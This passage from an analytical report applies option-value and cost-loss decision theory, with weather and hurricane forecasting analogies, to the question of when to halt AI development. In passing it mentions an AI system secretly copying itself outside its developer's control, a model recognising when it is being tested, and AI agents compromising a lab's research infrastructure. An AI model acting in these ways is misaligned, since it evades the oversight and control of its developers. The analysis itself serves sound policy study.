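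Without any new information, continuing would be worth only 0.8, so 10.0 of the 10.8 is QOV. The option value now favors continuing instead of halting because we changed which step rules out the other. The probability of danger, the size of the catastrophe and the quality of the evidence are the same as before.

The Dixit–Pindyck value of postponing the halt is also 10.0. The two values are equal here because an uninformed decision maker would continue, and being able to halt later without new information adds nothing.

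The option value can favour continuing even when danger looks much more likely. Suppose the probability of danger is 0.2. Continuing regardless of the evidence would then have an average value of −20 + 9.6 = −10.4, far worse than the 0 from a permanent halt. But continuing for one more safe period, then halting if the news is bad, is worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. Rinehart's argument for postponing AI laws has this form.

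### The break-even formula

In reality h and s probably both lie somewhere between 0 and 1. Going back to a 0.1 probability of danger, suppose that a halt that sticks is worth nothing and one that doesn't is worth 9.72, as before. So

value of halting = 9.72(1 − s)

The chance of passing the point of no return subtracts 0.1 × h × 100 from the 10.8 that safe waiting would be worth:

value of continuing = 10.8 − 10h

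Halting is better when 9.72(1 − s) is greater than 10.8 − 10h, which rearranges to

h > 0.108 + 0.972s

If a halt has no chance of becoming permanent, it is the better choice once the chance that waiting passes the point of no return (h) exceeds about 11%. If the chance that a halt becomes permanent (s) is 20%, the threshold for h is about 30%. Each additional percentage point of s raises the threshold by nearly one point. Once s is above about 92%, a halt is not justified at any value of h.

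The essay on an indefinite AI pause estimated the probability of one at 10% to 50%. This is the chance that such a pause happens at all, so it isn't quite the same as s. But if s were in that range, the threshold for h would be between 21% and 59%.

The general formula shows where these numbers come from. Let p be the probability of danger, L the loss from catastrophe, B the benefit if development is benign, and d the share of later value that survives a one-period halt. Halting is better when

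h × p × L > (1 − p) × B × [1 − d(1 − s)]

The left side is the average loss from one more period of development, and the right side is the average benefit of AI multiplied by the share of that benefit a halt would lose, through either delay or a permanent ban. This is the cost–loss rule again, except that the relevant probability is now p × h, the chance that this particular period makes a catastrophe unavoidable. So someone who thinks AI development is quite likely to end badly, but not because of anything that will happen in the next month, can consistently oppose a halt this month.

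The thresholds for h are sensitive to the invented figures. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Threshold for h if a halt never sticks | Threshold for h if s is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 30% |
| Probability of danger is 5% | 23% | 64% |
| Probability of danger is 20% | 5% | 13% |
| Catastrophe costs 200 | 5% | 15% |
| Benign development yields 24 | 22% | 60% |
| A halt costs 1% of later value instead of 10% | 1% | 22% |

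The last row matters for people who hope to make a halt acceptable by making it short. If the halt is sure to end, cutting the loss from delay to a tenth cuts the threshold to a tenth. If the halt has a 20% chance of sticking, the same cut only lowers the threshold from 30% to 22%, because most of the expected loss comes from the possible ban. Lowering s or making a ban easier to repeal would do more. If a halt that stuck still preserved half of the later value, a 20% chance of sticking would have the same effect as a 10% chance, and the threshold would be 21%.

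The formula also assumes that the decision maker will halt promptly if the evidence shows danger and there is still time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this fails, perhaps because companies resist or a legislature can't agree. Continuing is then worth 9.8 − 9h, and halting now is better once h exceeds 1% if the halt never sticks, or 22% if s is 20%. Advocates of waiting therefore need both a low estimate of h and a reason to believe the later halt would happen.

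Both values hold only if everyone learns the full truth in one period, whatever the decision maker chooses. If the evidence were partial, or stopped arriving during a halt, the two values would fall by different amounts.

### When the prospect of learning favours caution

In economics, the *irreversibility effect* is the claim that people should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step if they expect to learn more later. It holds only under certain conditions.

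Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares two decision makers who start with the same beliefs but expect evidence of different quality before their second decision. One source of evidence is better than another if nobody, whatever their aims, would be worse off using it. In an all-or-nothing choice with one irreversible step, better evidence can raise the value of postponing the step but can't lower it, and it doesn't help someone who has already taken the step. So anyone who would postpone when expecting poor evidence would also postpone when expecting good evidence, whatever their attitude to risk.

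The proof covers the first AI example, in which only going ahead was irreversible. It doesn't cover a case in which halting and continuing might both be irreversible, because better evidence then raises the value of both choices. In the break-even calculation, learning the truth adds 9(1 − s) to the value of halting and 10(1 − h) to the value of continuing, so it strengthens the case for halting only if h is greater than 0.1 + 0.9s.

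Even then, halting may not be the better choice. Suppose s is 20% and h is 29%. Learning adds 7.2 to the value of halting and 7.1 to the value of continuing, so the prospect of learning is on balance a reason to halt. But it only narrows the lead of continuing from 0.22 to 0.12. The totals are 7.78 for halting and 7.9 for continuing, so the decision maker should still continue.

Option value is harder to calculate when the choice is one of degree, such as how tightly a government caps the computing power that companies use for training. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warned that some conclusions about option value need to be modified for such choices. Epstein's examples show how. In one, a planner decides how much farmland to turn permanently into highways. Expecting better evidence later about the value of each always leads the planner to pave the same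 amount or less in the first period.

In another example, a person divides their wealth between spending now and saving for two later periods. Spending is irreversible, and some evidence about investment returns will arrive before the second decision. Expecting this evidence gives the person a reason to save more, so that they have more to invest when it arrives. But the evidence will also help them invest better, so they can expect to be better off later and can afford to spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on how willing the person is to spend different amounts in different periods. Someone who strongly prefers even spending will save less than they would if they didn't expect to learn anything.

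Under Epstein's general theorem, the effect of better evidence on the first-period choice depends on how the benefit of choosing slightly more varies with people's later beliefs. Better evidence spreads those beliefs further apart, towards certainty in one direction or the other, without changing the average belief. If a graph of the benefit against beliefs curves upwards (is convex), this spread raises the average benefit, and people should choose a larger amount. If it curves downwards, they should choose a smaller amount. If it does neither consistently, the best choice can be larger or smaller, depending on the evidence.

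*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies the theorem to a product that may turn out to be toxic. Society decides how much to consume now, and part of it stays in the environment and adds to any later damage. Scientists will provide evidence about the damage before society decides how much to consume next. As in the savings example, better science is a reason to consume more now because it improves society's future prospects. It is also a reason to consume less now, because later consumption will depend on the scientists' findings and future welfare will be less predictable.

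The balance depends on two features of society's preferences. *Risk aversion*, A, measures how much people dislike a gamble. *Prudence*, P, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. If v is the value of consumption, then A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that when the damage has only two possible levels, better science justifies lower consumption now if and only if P is at least 2A. For a common family of preferences with constant *relative* risk aversion γ, this condition holds only if γ is at most 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares.

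Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the product from the environment faster than it decays. In their numerical example, the evidence could move the probability of high damage from 50% to as much as 70% or as little as 30%. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of this evidence cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 if people could remove the product, and to less than 2 if they couldn't. With γ at 2 and irreversible damage, better evidence sometimes lowered consumption and sometimes raised it.

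Narain and colleagues reply that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The two groups disagree partly because Gollier and colleagues were looking for preferences that guarantee more caution whatever the evidence turns out to be. Without that guarantee, caution can still be right in a particular case, as their own simulation with γ at 2 shows. Narain and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failure in the savings problem. In their simulations, an unwillingness to shift consumption between periods caused it, and high risk aversion alone did not. They kept this conclusion in a later version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005).

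Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, still conclude that the option-value argument for precaution has a "weak economic basis", because effects like these can outweigh the option value. For AI, this warning applies mainly to caps and slowdowns. It is also unclear whether a γ estimated from the stock market is a good guide to how a society should weigh a catastrophe.

### Why a positive option value doesn't settle the matter

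The QOV is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to postpone the step. It leaves out the downsides of postponing, so it can be positive even when postponing is a mistake. Therefore, although the QOV can't be negative, it isn't a permanent argument for halting.

If the probability of danger in the first AI example is only 1%, with h at 1 and s at 0, going ahead is worth −1 + 11.88 = 10.88. The QOV of a halt is 0.9 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9, and the SOV is 0.9 × 10.88 = 9.79. Their sum, 10.69, is slightly less than 10.88, so the decision maker should go ahead, even though this risks a permanent catastrophe that another period of study would have prevented. Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable should question the 1% or the −100, because the QOV already includes everything the evidence could achieve.

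For the same reason, adding the QOV to a calculation that already allows for later decisions counts it twice. The 9.72 for halting already includes the 9.0, because it comes from working out what the decision maker would do after each possible discovery. Adding the 9.0 again would raise the value of halting to 18.72, and in a close case this error could reverse the decision. The OECD chapter makes this point by quoting an environmental economics textbook, according to which someone who already plans each later decision correctly has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

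The chapter also reports that few people have measured the size of the QOV in practice. In Clear Lake, Iowa, 158 residents considered whether to pay for cleaner water immediately or decide a year later with better information. They valued keeping the decision open at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that the option value mattered considerably less than more ordinary factors, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world and how fast that value would rise as forests became scarcer.

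## Deciding at each new report whether to halt or wait

The calculations so far assumed that one period would be enough to learn whether AI development is dangerous. A real report, such as a monthly assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research, would probably only raise or lower the probability that it is. The decision maker would then have to choose again between halting and waiting, using the new probability, and do the same the month after. Jewson and colleagues derived a rule for such problems from the case of the event organiser who can cancel on Thursday or on Friday.

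### The cost of waiting for one more report

Write C₂ for the cost of halting now, C₁ for the cost of halting after the next report, and L for the loss from a catastrophe. The derivation starts with the later decision. Once the next report is out, the decision maker faces the one-shot choice and should halt if the probability of danger is above C₁/L. Nobody knows yet what that probability will be, but the decision maker can estimate two things in advance:

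- p′ is the chance that the next report will put the probability above C₁/L, and so lead to a halt.
- p̂ is the probability of danger that will remain if it doesn't.

Someone who waits will halt next month with chance p′, at a cost of C₁. Otherwise they will continue, and then either nothing goes wrong, which costs nothing, or a catastrophe happens, with probability p̂, and costs L. The average cost of waiting is therefore

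p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L

and halting now is better if C₂ is lower than this. (The preprint's version of the inequality lacks a minus sign, but the expected utilities that lead to it are correct.) Rearranging gives the condition for halting now as

p′ > (C₂ − p̂L) / (C₁ − p̂L)

If the two costs are equal, the right-hand side is 1. Since p′ can't be more than 1, the organiser should never cancel on Thursday. Friday's forecast is free, and nothing gets worse overnight. Likewise, if a halt cost no more next month and AI development could not pass the point of no return in the meantime, waiting for the report would be at least as good as halting now, even if today's probability of danger were 90%. So in this model, halting before the next report is better only if waiting would make a halt more costly or development could pass the point of no return first.

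In the first cost–loss example, a catastrophe costs 100, the probability of danger is 10%, and the one-shot rule favours a halt at a cost of 8. Suppose a halt would still cost 8 next month, and the next report has a 20% chance of raising the probability to 40% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 2.5%. The two results must average out to today's 10% (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10), because anyone who expects next month's probability to be higher on average should already have raised today's.

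The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 100 = 1.6 + 2.0 = 3.6. This is 4.4 less than the loss from halting now, and the whole difference is the quasi-option value of postponing the halt.

### Adding the no-return chance

The average loss of 3.6 from waiting leaves out h, the chance that the point of no return has already passed when an alarm comes. Out of a hundred decisions like this one, 20 would lead to an alarm, and development would really be dangerous in eight of those. If it is already too late in some of the eight, the decision maker bears the loss from halting and suffers the catastrophe anyway. This adds 0.08 × h × 100, or 8h, to the average loss. Dangerous cases without an alarm add nothing more, because the 3.6 already includes their full loss.

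Waiting therefore costs 3.6 + 8h. Halting costs 8, so waiting pays only while h is below 55%.

The limit on h is much lower if the next report is vaguer. Suppose it will move the probability only to 13% or 7%, with equal chances. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.07 × 100 = 7.5, plus 0.5 × 0.13 × h × 100 = 6.5h for alarms that come too late, so the limit on h falls to 8%.

Both cases start from a 10% probability of danger, and the one-shot rule treats them identically. Jewson and colleagues remark that Thursday's forecast doesn't appear explicitly in their rule at all. It matters only through p′ and p̂, which also depend on how much the forecast is likely to change. For any report, with q as the probability of danger after an alarm, the cost of waiting is

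p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L + h × p′ × q × L

The 55% limit is far above the 11% threshold in the earlier break-even calculation, mainly because the two calculations treat a halt differently. Cancelling an event is final, so this model treats a halt as a single decision that costs 8 and removes the danger. But a decision maker could halt only until the next report. Suppose that a one-month halt costs 1 and that the same report arrives during it. The decision maker then has the same choices as before, so the total cost is 1 + 3.6 = 4.6. Waiting costs 3.6 + 8h, so the short halt is better once h is above 12.5%. With perfect evidence and a short halt that costs 1.08, the same method gives the earlier 11%.

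The 55% limit applies to the choice between waiting and a long, expensive halt. A short halt may still be better than waiting even when a long one is not. It loses this advantage if evidence stops arriving during the halt, and it costs more if it might become permanent.

### How the threshold for halting moves

The table shows, for three kinds of report, how high the probability of danger must be before a permanent halt is better than waiting. The weak and sharp reports are from the examples: the weak one gives an alarm in 65% of dangerous cases and 48% of benign ones, and the sharp one in 80% of dangerous cases and 13% of benign ones. The perfect report is never wrong. Halting now carries a loss of 8 in every row.

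| No-return chance (h) | Cost of halting next month | Threshold with a weak report | Threshold with a sharp report | Threshold with a perfect report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 11% | 27% | 100% |
| 10% | 8 | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| 30% | 8 | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| 0% | 16 | 8% | 19% | 50% |
| 10% | 16 | 8% | 15% | 31% |

A sharper report raises the threshold because it is more likely to prevent a needless halt. A higher h or a greater loss from halting later lowers it. At a 10% probability of danger, the case for waiting remains good after a moderate rise in either if the report is sharp, but a small rise can remove it if the report is weak. For example, with a weak report and h at zero, the case for waiting disappears if the loss from halting next month is 9 instead of 8.

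Every threshold in the table is at least 8%, the threshold under the one-shot rule. Someone who waits can always decide never to halt, so the expected loss from waiting is at most pL. The prospect of another report can therefore justify delaying a halt that is justified under the one-shot rule, but it can't justify a long halt that isn't. It can justify a short halt at a lower probability, because halting briefly is a way to get the report safely.

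### Three decisions and backward induction

With more than two decision dates, the standard method is *backward induction*, which solves the last decision first. Once we know what the last decision is worth in every possible situation, we can use those values to solve the one before it, and so on back to the present. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the general theory in the 1950s under the name *dynamic programming*.

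Suppose the sharp report comes out twice, a month apart, with independent errors, and the decision after the second report is the last chance to halt. To begin with, h is zero and a halt always costs 8.

1. **The last decision.** After two alarms, the probability of danger is 80%. After one alarm, in either month, it is 13%. After none, it is 0.6%. The decision maker should halt if it is above 8%, so a single alarm is enough.
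2. **The decision after the first report.** If there was an alarm, the probability is now 40%. The second report could bring it down only to 13%, which would still justify a halt, so there is nothing to gain by waiting for it. If there was no alarm, the probability is 2.5%, and waiting is clearly better than paying 8. There is a 15% chance of an alarm in the second month, which adds 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 to the average cost. The danger that both reports miss adds 0.5, for a total of 1.7.
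3. **The decision today.** Waiting costs 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1.7 = 2.96, compared with 8 for halting.

With only one report to come, the loss from waiting was 3.6, so the second report is worth 0.64. It is worth less if waiting is risky. When h is 10% a month, it reduces the loss from waiting only from 4.4 to about 4.1. When h is above about 23% a month, it is worth nothing, because by the time a late alarm came, the point of no return would too often have passed for a halt to be worthwhile. The limit on h for the first month of waiting therefore stays at 55%. The promise of many more reports over the coming year is a weak reason to wait if the first few months are the dangerous ones.

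The example also assumes that the two reports are independent, which may overstate the value of the second. If both relied on the same flawed benchmark, the second might repeat the first one's mistake, and in the extreme case it would add nothing. Meteorologists faced a similar problem. In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks recounts that Allan Murphy and colleagues published a model of repeated cost–loss decisions in 1985. Three years later, Murphy and Edward Epstein (a meteorologist, unrelated to the economist's theorem above) extended it to weather and forecasts that are correlated from one day to the next.

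In Wilks's two-day version, protection lasts for only one period. A fruit grower might protect a crop from frost tonight at cost C and have to decide again tomorrow, but can lose the crop, worth L, only once. If V is the average cost of the nights still to come, the grower should protect the crop tonight if the probability of frost exceeds C/(L − V). This is slightly higher than C/L, because a grower who loses the crop tonight saves the cost of protecting it later. With C at 8, L at 100 and one more night to come, the threshold is at most 8.7%.

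A halt that a government has to renew every month is more like protecting a crop, which may have to be done repeatedly, than cancelling an event. One month's halt may cost little, but if the danger doesn't recede and no new evidence arrives, the government will face the same decision and the same cost next month. It should therefore compare the catastrophe with the total cost of the halt for as long as it expects to keep renewing it.

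A decision tree for such a problem soon becomes too large to draw in full. Wilks explains that the calculation stays manageable if a few quantities can summarise everything about the past that still matters. Wilks and a colleague used six such quantities to model 62 days of decisions about watering lettuce, three for the crop and soil and three for recent forecasts. A model for AI would need at least the probability of danger, the chance that the point of no return has already passed, and how much would be lost by halting now.

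### How well the method works for weather

Jewson and colleagues tested their rule against three simpler policies: always deciding on the first forecast, always waiting for the second, and applying the one-shot rule to each forecast in turn. They counted a temperature in the top 30% as bad weather. The cost of cancelling late ranged from 10% to 60% of the loss, and cancelling early was up to 38% cheaper.

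In 10,000 simulated cases, no simpler policy beat the full rule, and which one came second depended on the costs. The full rule helped most when all the options were reasonable. If cancelling early was no cheaper, always waiting did just as well, and if it was much cheaper, the decision was essentially whether to cancel at once. The researchers then used real forecasts for 2,760 summer days in Stockholm. The full rule did best at most settings, but applying the one-shot rule twice sometimes beat it when late cancellation cost 50% or 60% of the loss. They attributed this mostly to noise in the smaller sample.

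To use the rule, they needed p′ and p̂ before the second forecast existed. They simulated many possible second forecasts, counted how many would lead to a cancellation, and averaged the chance of bad weather in the rest. For forecasts with normally distributed errors, this requires only the standard deviation of each forecast's errors. If these are s₂ for the early forecast and s₁ for the late one, the standard deviation of the change between forecasts is √(s₂² − s₁²). In Stockholm they were 4.21 and 3.79 degrees, so the forecast typically changed by about 1.8 degrees. If the second forecast were hardly more accurate than the first, the two would hardly differ, and there would be little reason to wait.

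Hurricanes are a closer parallel to AI because the cost of acting late rises steeply. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, modeled the choice facing someone like a naval commander, who can send ships out of port before a storm arrives. Lederer (2008), in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, describes their model in detail. The model uses the tracks of 538 Atlantic storms to estimate how a storm at each point on a grid will move over the next six hours. Preparing costs 10% of the preventable loss if there is enough time to finish. With less time, the cost rises, reaching 100% when the storm arrives.

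The model works backwards from landfall. The cost of a storm striking an unprepared port is set to 1. For every earlier position, the cost of waiting is the probability-weighted average cost of the positions the storm could reach in the next six hours. The commander prepares if doing so costs no more than waiting. Regnier and Harr compared this with a commander who applies the one-shot rule every six hours and never considers that the forecast will improve.

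Planning for forecasts to improve saved up to 6% of total costs at Norfolk, Virginia, and up to 8% at Galveston, Texas. It saved the most when preparations took between 24 and 60 hours, because updated forecasts are often very informative in that window. In 10,000 simulated storms, false alarms fell by about 25%, but slightly more storms struck an unprepared port. This was worthwhile when preparing cost a tenth of the loss. If the loss were far larger relative to the cost of preparing, as many people believe it is for AI, the best policy would allow fewer such strikes.

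The savings may look small because they are measured against a commander who also reconsiders every six hours. They therefore include only the extra benefit of anticipating later forecasts, not the benefit of being able to decide again. Regnier and Harr's conference paper, *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, also includes a rule that keeps the form of the one-shot rule but allows for later forecasts: prepare if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting. They calculate that value using the full model. In the AI example with the sharp report and h at zero, continuing regardless of the evidence costs 10 and waiting for the report costs 3.6, so the value of waiting is 6.4. A halt costs 8, and it would have to cost less than 3.6 to be worth ordering immediately.

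Even good policies produce many false alarms when preparation takes a long time. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, Regnier (2008) calculated that if officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be unnecessary at typical evacuation times, and more than 90% in some places. In the AI example, a halt ordered today would be unnecessary 90% of the time, and one ordered after the sharp report's alarm would be unnecessary 60% of the time. A high rate of false alarms doesn't show that a policy is wrong, because missing very few disasters can require acting on many false alarms.

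Officials who need less time to act can avoid some false alarms. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to study decisions that officials must make 48 to 72 hours ahead. In some regions, each six-hour cut in the required lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Similarly, a government that could stop training within days could probably wait for better evidence than one that needed six months, without taking a greater risk. Estimates of h should therefore include the time needed to carry out a halt as part of the waiting period.

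False alarms can also make the next decision harder. According to FIU News' *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), a study led by statistician Sneh Gulati and meteorologist Buck Sampson includes the long-term loss of public trust among the costs of a bad forecast. If an unnecessary AI halt made people less willing to accept another, they would be less protected later. But waiting through a real alarm could also damage trust.

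### What doesn't carry over to AI

Meteorologists can use these methods because storms recur. The record behind the hurricane model covers 53 years, and Wilks cites a check of about 12,000 American rain forecasts from a single half-year. Forecasters therefore know how often a 30% chance of rain is followed by rain, and how much accuracy improves from one day to the next. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) reports that 72-hour forecasts of hurricane tracks had become more accurate than 24-hour forecasts were 40 years earlier. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of AI takeoff, because there has been no takeoff to check them against.

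A partial substitute is to study how forecasts change. *Sequential Decision Problems*, a management paper from 1969, proposed using a forecaster's past revisions to predict the size of the next one, and found that in several real cases the revisions mostly behaved as if each were independent of the last. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *Information forecasting for hurricane preparation*, argue that decision makers need an estimate of how much the forecast will improve if they wait. Jewson and colleagues likewise want forecasters to publish how much their forecasts are likely to change. People who assess AI could do the same by stating which results they expect next month and how far each would move their probability of danger. This would give decision makers an estimate of p′, but a record of revisions can't show whether the forecasts are any good, since forecasters who revise very little may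 be either well informed or stubborn.

Officials can also count their false alarms with hurricanes, because everyone can see where the storm went whether or not the city evacuated. But if governments halt AI development and no catastrophe follows, they may never know whether the halt was necessary. Officials watching a storm also know roughly how many hours they have left, whereas the point of no return for AI could pass without anyone noticing, for example if an AI system had secretly copied itself to computers outside its developer's control.

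Finally, decisions about AI development affect both the danger and the evidence, whereas evacuating Galveston doesn't affect the hurricane. The decision maker therefore can't simply look up h or the quality of the next report.

### Why h needs recomputing every time

During a takeoff, an estimate of h could go out of date within weeks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its growing computing power between customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The main scenario takes its assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It lasts 18 months, from the full automation of software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control.

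Gan measures the danger as a *hazard rate*, which is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. The rate starts at 0.0047, or about a 0.5% chance in the first month. It ends at 1.20, which would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe if it held for a month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

Gan chose a steep rise to match one group's judgments, so the scenario isn't evidence that the danger will build up this way. Gan notes that other forecasters put the total far below 75%. The hazard rate is also not quite the same as h, which assumes that development is dangerous and concerns the last moment at which a halt would help. That moment could come before the loss of control. But if AI speeds up AI research, most of the risk could plausibly come late and quickly. In Gan's scenario, someone who correctly estimated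 the monthly risk at the start and still used that figure at the end would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 100.

Waiting can also reduce the benefit of a halt. In Gan's model, a pause helps because safety research continues, but existing AI systems remain dangerous during the pause. If safety research keeps its usual share of computing power, a short pause lowers total risk most when it starts at the beginning, and does more harm than good when it starts after about month 16. By then the systems in use are already very dangerous, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

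One argument for waiting is that researchers may learn more about safety from stronger models. Gan tested this by moving a 12-month pause to different dates. If safety research is equally productive throughout and none of it goes out of date, pausing at the start is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If the research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to pause is just after month nine. But that pause still leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate one. An authority that might misjudge the timing would risk a lot by waiting to gain those three percentage points.

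Besides using an old estimate of h, a decision maker could go wrong by waiting again after an alarm. The cost of 3.6 in the first example depends on officials halting after an alarm. If they respond to every alarm by asking for one more report, they will never halt, and the average cost of waiting will be the full 10, compared with 8 for halting at the start.

A series of ambiguous reports can do similar damage more slowly. Suppose the evidence keeps leaving the probability of danger at 10%, h is 5% a month, and nobody can tell whether the point of no return has passed. Every month, the decision maker expects the next report to be the weak one from the earlier example, which will move the probability to 13% or 7%. Waiting for it appears to carry an expected loss of 7.8, slightly less than the 8 lost by halting, so they wait. After five months, the point of no return has passed in 23% of the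 dangerous cases. A halt is now less likely to work and would prevent an average loss of only 7.7. That is less than the 8 lost by halting, so the one-shot rule now favours continuing, even though nobody has learned that AI is any safer.

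## Estimating how much clearer the evidence will become

Waiting for another report is a bet that it could change the decision. How good the bet is depends partly on how strong the evidence is likely to be and whether the same evidence would arrive during a halt. If only further development can produce it, a decision maker who halts will face the same choice later and know no more than before.

### How strong a reading has to be

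Signs of takeoff affect the decision only by changing the probability of danger. Suppose, to use invented figures, there is a 20% chance that takeoff has begun. If it has, continued development would lead to catastrophe 40% of the time, and if it hasn't, 2.5% of the time. The probability of danger is then 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10%. A perfect test for takeoff would move it to 40% or 2.5%, as the sharp report did in the earlier example. Measuring the speed of AI research could not move it further. That would require evidence about whether people could control the systems that takeoff produces.

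Real tests are weaker, and the strength of a reading is measured by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing it under takeoff divided by the probability of seeing it under ordinary progress. Multiplying the prior odds of takeoff by this ratio gives the updated odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, so a reading that is twice as likely under takeoff raises them to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance. With the figures above, the one-shot rule favours a halt when the chance of takeoff exceeds about 15%. It therefore favours a halt at 20%, and a reading could reverse that only if it were at least about 1.5 times as likely under ordinary progress as under takeoff.

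A reading can look dramatic and still have a ratio close to 1. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with nine tenths of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Revenue will be better evidence about takeoff once Anthropic makes up most of the total, because continued tenfold growth would then be a real acceleration for the whole industry.

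### Learning by scaling and learning with time

Some evidence appears only when someone builds or deploys more capable systems (*learning by scaling*), while other evidence accumulates even if capability stays fixed (*learning with time*). Economists call these learning by doing and learning by waiting. The second name is confusing here because learning by waiting continues during a halt, which this report treats as the alternative to waiting.

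Researchers need to scale up to learn whether the next model will speed up research more than the last one did. During a halt to training, they could still study whether an existing model would deceive its users, and how much they learn would depend largely on how long they have. Current models would also stay in use, so evidence about accidents and misuse would keep coming in. Some evidence requires neither scaling nor time, because it is already in company files that outsiders haven't seen.

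The two-period example shows how likely a halt must be to bring decisive evidence for it to be better than continuing. With h at 0.5 and s at 0, one more period of development that reveals the whole truth is worth 10.8 − 10 × 0.5 = 5.8. As before, a halt that brings no evidence is worth 0.72 if the second choice is final, which is always less than continuing, worth at least 0.8. A halt with a chance q of bringing decisive evidence is worth 0.72 + 9q, so it is better than continuing only when q is above 56%. That threshold rises to 90% when h is 0.2 and falls to 23% when h is 0.8.

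This comparison is generous to waiting, because another period of development might not settle the question either. If it does so with chance c, and the decision maker otherwise goes ahead uninformed, waiting is worth 0.8 + 10c(1 − h). Halting is then better when

9q > 0.08 + 10c(1 − h)

With h at 0.5, q has to be a little more than half of c. For example, if development had a 40% chance of producing decisive evidence, a halt would need only a 23% chance. How the two chances compare usually matters more than how high either one is.

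The required q of 56% also depends heavily on the second choice being final. If a decision maker who learned nothing from a halt could return to the original choice, the halt would risk only a tenth of 5.8 in delay, and q would need to be only 13%. This makes the case for a short halt much stronger, but the case weakens quickly if halts tend to stick. With s at 10%, the required q rises from 13% to 27%.

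### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can never scale back down. Its knowledge depends on the level it has reached and on how much time has passed. The company learns immediately from scaling up, but it can't undo the step if the news is bad. It also learns while holding the level fixed, but this delays any benefits.

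The two sources of evidence can depend on each other. A side effect might become visible only after a technology has operated at a high level for a long time, so neither a brief trial at that level nor a long trial at a lower level would reveal it. New evidence can also change what an old result means. An AI system's good behaviour in last year's tests would be less reassuring if researchers found that a newer system could recognise when it was being tested.

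A regulator in this model knows no more than the company, and possibly much less. The company is also more willing to gamble than society is, either because other people bear part of the harm or because it would take an outsized share of the gains. The regulator could respond with taxes, a fixed cap or other rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information, and updates it as new evidence arrives. A halt is a cap held at the current level.

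Their first theorem shows that when a regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much risk it will accept, no rule does better in the worst case than the adaptive speed limit. The regulator can't guarantee a better result than it would get by running the technology itself, because the company might know nothing extra. The speed limit always does at least that well. A company that does know more might stay below the cap, but because it is less cautious than society, any news bad enough to slow it down is also bad enough that society gains from the slowdown.

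Several rules can offer the same guarantee at the start, but the second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, only the adaptive speed limit remains worth keeping whatever happens later. Under another rule, a company might speed up or stop just to influence what the regulator does next. The regulator might also learn enough about the company to see that the rule no longer makes sense, or lose its reason to follow through once the technology has advanced. The adaptive speed limit therefore doesn't require the regulator to bind itself in advance.

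Neither theorem determines how high the cap should be, and a rule with the best worst case needn't be the best on average. The basic model has only one company, so no rival can overtake it. It also assumes that the regulator can always observe the level and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that their results still hold if people can make a bad technology safe over time, even when this becomes harder at higher levels.

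Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and scaling has taught us a great deal. Their point about learning is fair. But they made the claim about harm in June 2026, a month before OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A good record so far is also only moderate evidence about the next step, since a danger that appears only above some level of capability would not have shown up in weaker systems.

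### When slowing down is informative

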